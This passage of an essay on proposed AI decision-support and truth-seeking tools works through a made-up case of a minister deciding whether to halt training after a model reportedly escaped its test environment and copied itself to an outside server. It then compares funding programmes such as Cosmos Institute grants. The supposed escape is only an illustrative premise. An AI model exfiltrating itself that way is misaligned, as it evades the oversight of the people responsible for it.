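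### A minister with two days to decide

Suppose that an AI company tells a technology minister that one of its models reached the internet during training through a fault in its test environment. The company says that it has fixed the fault and that the model did no harm. A former employee says the model copied itself to an outside server. The minister can legally suspend the training run for a month, and has two days to decide. (The case is made up, but the tools come from the lists.)

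She first needs to know what happened, and the best evidence is in the company's logs. Automated OSINT could tell her how much money the company would lose from a delay, but not what the model did. Forethought's confidential monitoring might help more, because a trusted AI intermediary would read the logs and tell her whether they show a copy of the model leaving, without revealing the company's secrets. But the company would have to agree to this now or have set it up already. Finnveden's proposed laws concern persuasion and wouldn't let her demand the logs. But in Forethought's January list, he recommends working out what abilities government auditors would need to check AI companies' claims, and pressing governments to develop them. If her government had developed them, she would have engineers to send that afternoon, though they would still need permission to enter.

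For the conflicting accounts, Forethought suggests an "auto-Bayesian controversy resolver", which would calculate how likely each side is to be right and let readers enter their own starting assumptions. Suppose an internet provider reports a large transfer from the company's data centre, and such a report is three times as likely if the former employee is right as if he is wrong. If the minister had given him a 20% chance of being right, she should raise it to about 43%, while a sceptical adviser who started at 2% should move to about 6%.

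Whether this difference matters depends on what each mistake would cost. If a month's halt costs $50 million, and carrying on after a real escape would do $1 billion more damage than halting, she should halt when the probability is above

$$\frac{50}{1000} = 5\%.$$

Even her adviser should then favour a halt. But if the extra damage is only $200 million, the threshold is 25%, and the two of them disagree. So she most needs an estimate of the damage.

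This is where the forecasting tools are weakest. Forethought notes that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions, and proposes that its forecaster warn users when it has a poor record on a subject. Its scenario planner could simulate the month hundreds of times, with one AI acting as a "game master" that judges what each decision leads to. If the company moves its training abroad in 300 of 500 simulations, the estimated probability is 60%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. But if the game master overestimates how easily companies move, that bias affects all 500 simulations, and running more would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias.

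*Deep briefing*, another of the angels-on-the-shoulder, might be the most useful tool here. Forethought wants it to list the options, including ways to get missing information, and test each one for weaknesses. One option might be a three-day pause while independent engineers copy the logs, which would be much less disruptive than a month's halt. Forethought acknowledges that current models do worse when a decision depends heavily on the details of an unusual situation, so an experienced official should check the briefing.

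The minister may also be exhausted by the second evening. Forethought's "guardian angel" would look for signs of hurry or fatigue and might suggest a second opinion. But Forethought warns in a related sketch that important decision-makers in governments and AI companies may be among the people who would gain most from help with self-reflection but be least likely to use it.

Meanwhile, a reliability tracker might wrongly label the former employee untrustworthy. Journalists would see the label within minutes, and he would have no quick way to challenge it before she decided.

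### What other people already do

A list of projects doesn't have to include work that others are already doing. Newspapers employ reporters, courts hear defamation cases, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models good at other languages. The lists may omit such work because an extra dollar or engineer would make more difference elsewhere.

This is a good defence for leaving out investigative journalism and a fair one for leaving out languages, though a company could sell a fluent chatbot without finding reliable local sources for it. The defence is weaker for appeals and stopping rules. A court case could take years and may be too expensive for the person bringing it, so the toolmaker has to provide a quicker remedy. Outsiders also can't easily decide when a project should stop, because its developers usually know best how it is going.

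The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a group outside the lists' community, launched a $1 million grant programme with the Cosmos Institute for open-source AI projects that help people seek the truth. FIRE presented it as an alternative to censorship and control, whereas the certifiers and adjudicators proposed in *Truthful AI* would restrict what AI systems may say. The programme does have some connection to the lists' community, since *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking*, a notice on an effective altruism site, advertised it.

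Cosmos Institute chose 27 people from hundreds of applicants for its first round of grants, according to its *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. It wanted AI to raise counterarguments and prompt people to check evidence, much as Coefficient Giving's argument analysers would. Later projects included benchmarks, classifiers and a new encyclopaedia, according to the institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more*.

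Cosmos Institute pays more direct attention to the loss of skill. Its *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* describes a separate track for projects that help people practise judgment. An earlier grantee built Campus, a learning tool that adapts complex projects to a student's level and asks the student for input, according to *Cosmos Grants are back*. Campus is closer to training than to an adviser that supplies the answer, although showing that the skill lasts would require testing students without the tool.

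The programme is less suited to paying for years of operation. *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking* lists the usual amount as $1,000 to $10,000, with a working prototype due within 90 days. A small grant can still lead to something lasting, and one Cosmos grantee went on to co-found Sophron Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. But $10,000 wouldn't pay someone to handle appeals for long. A stopping rule would be much cheaper, since any funder could ask on its application form what result would persuade the applicant to give up.
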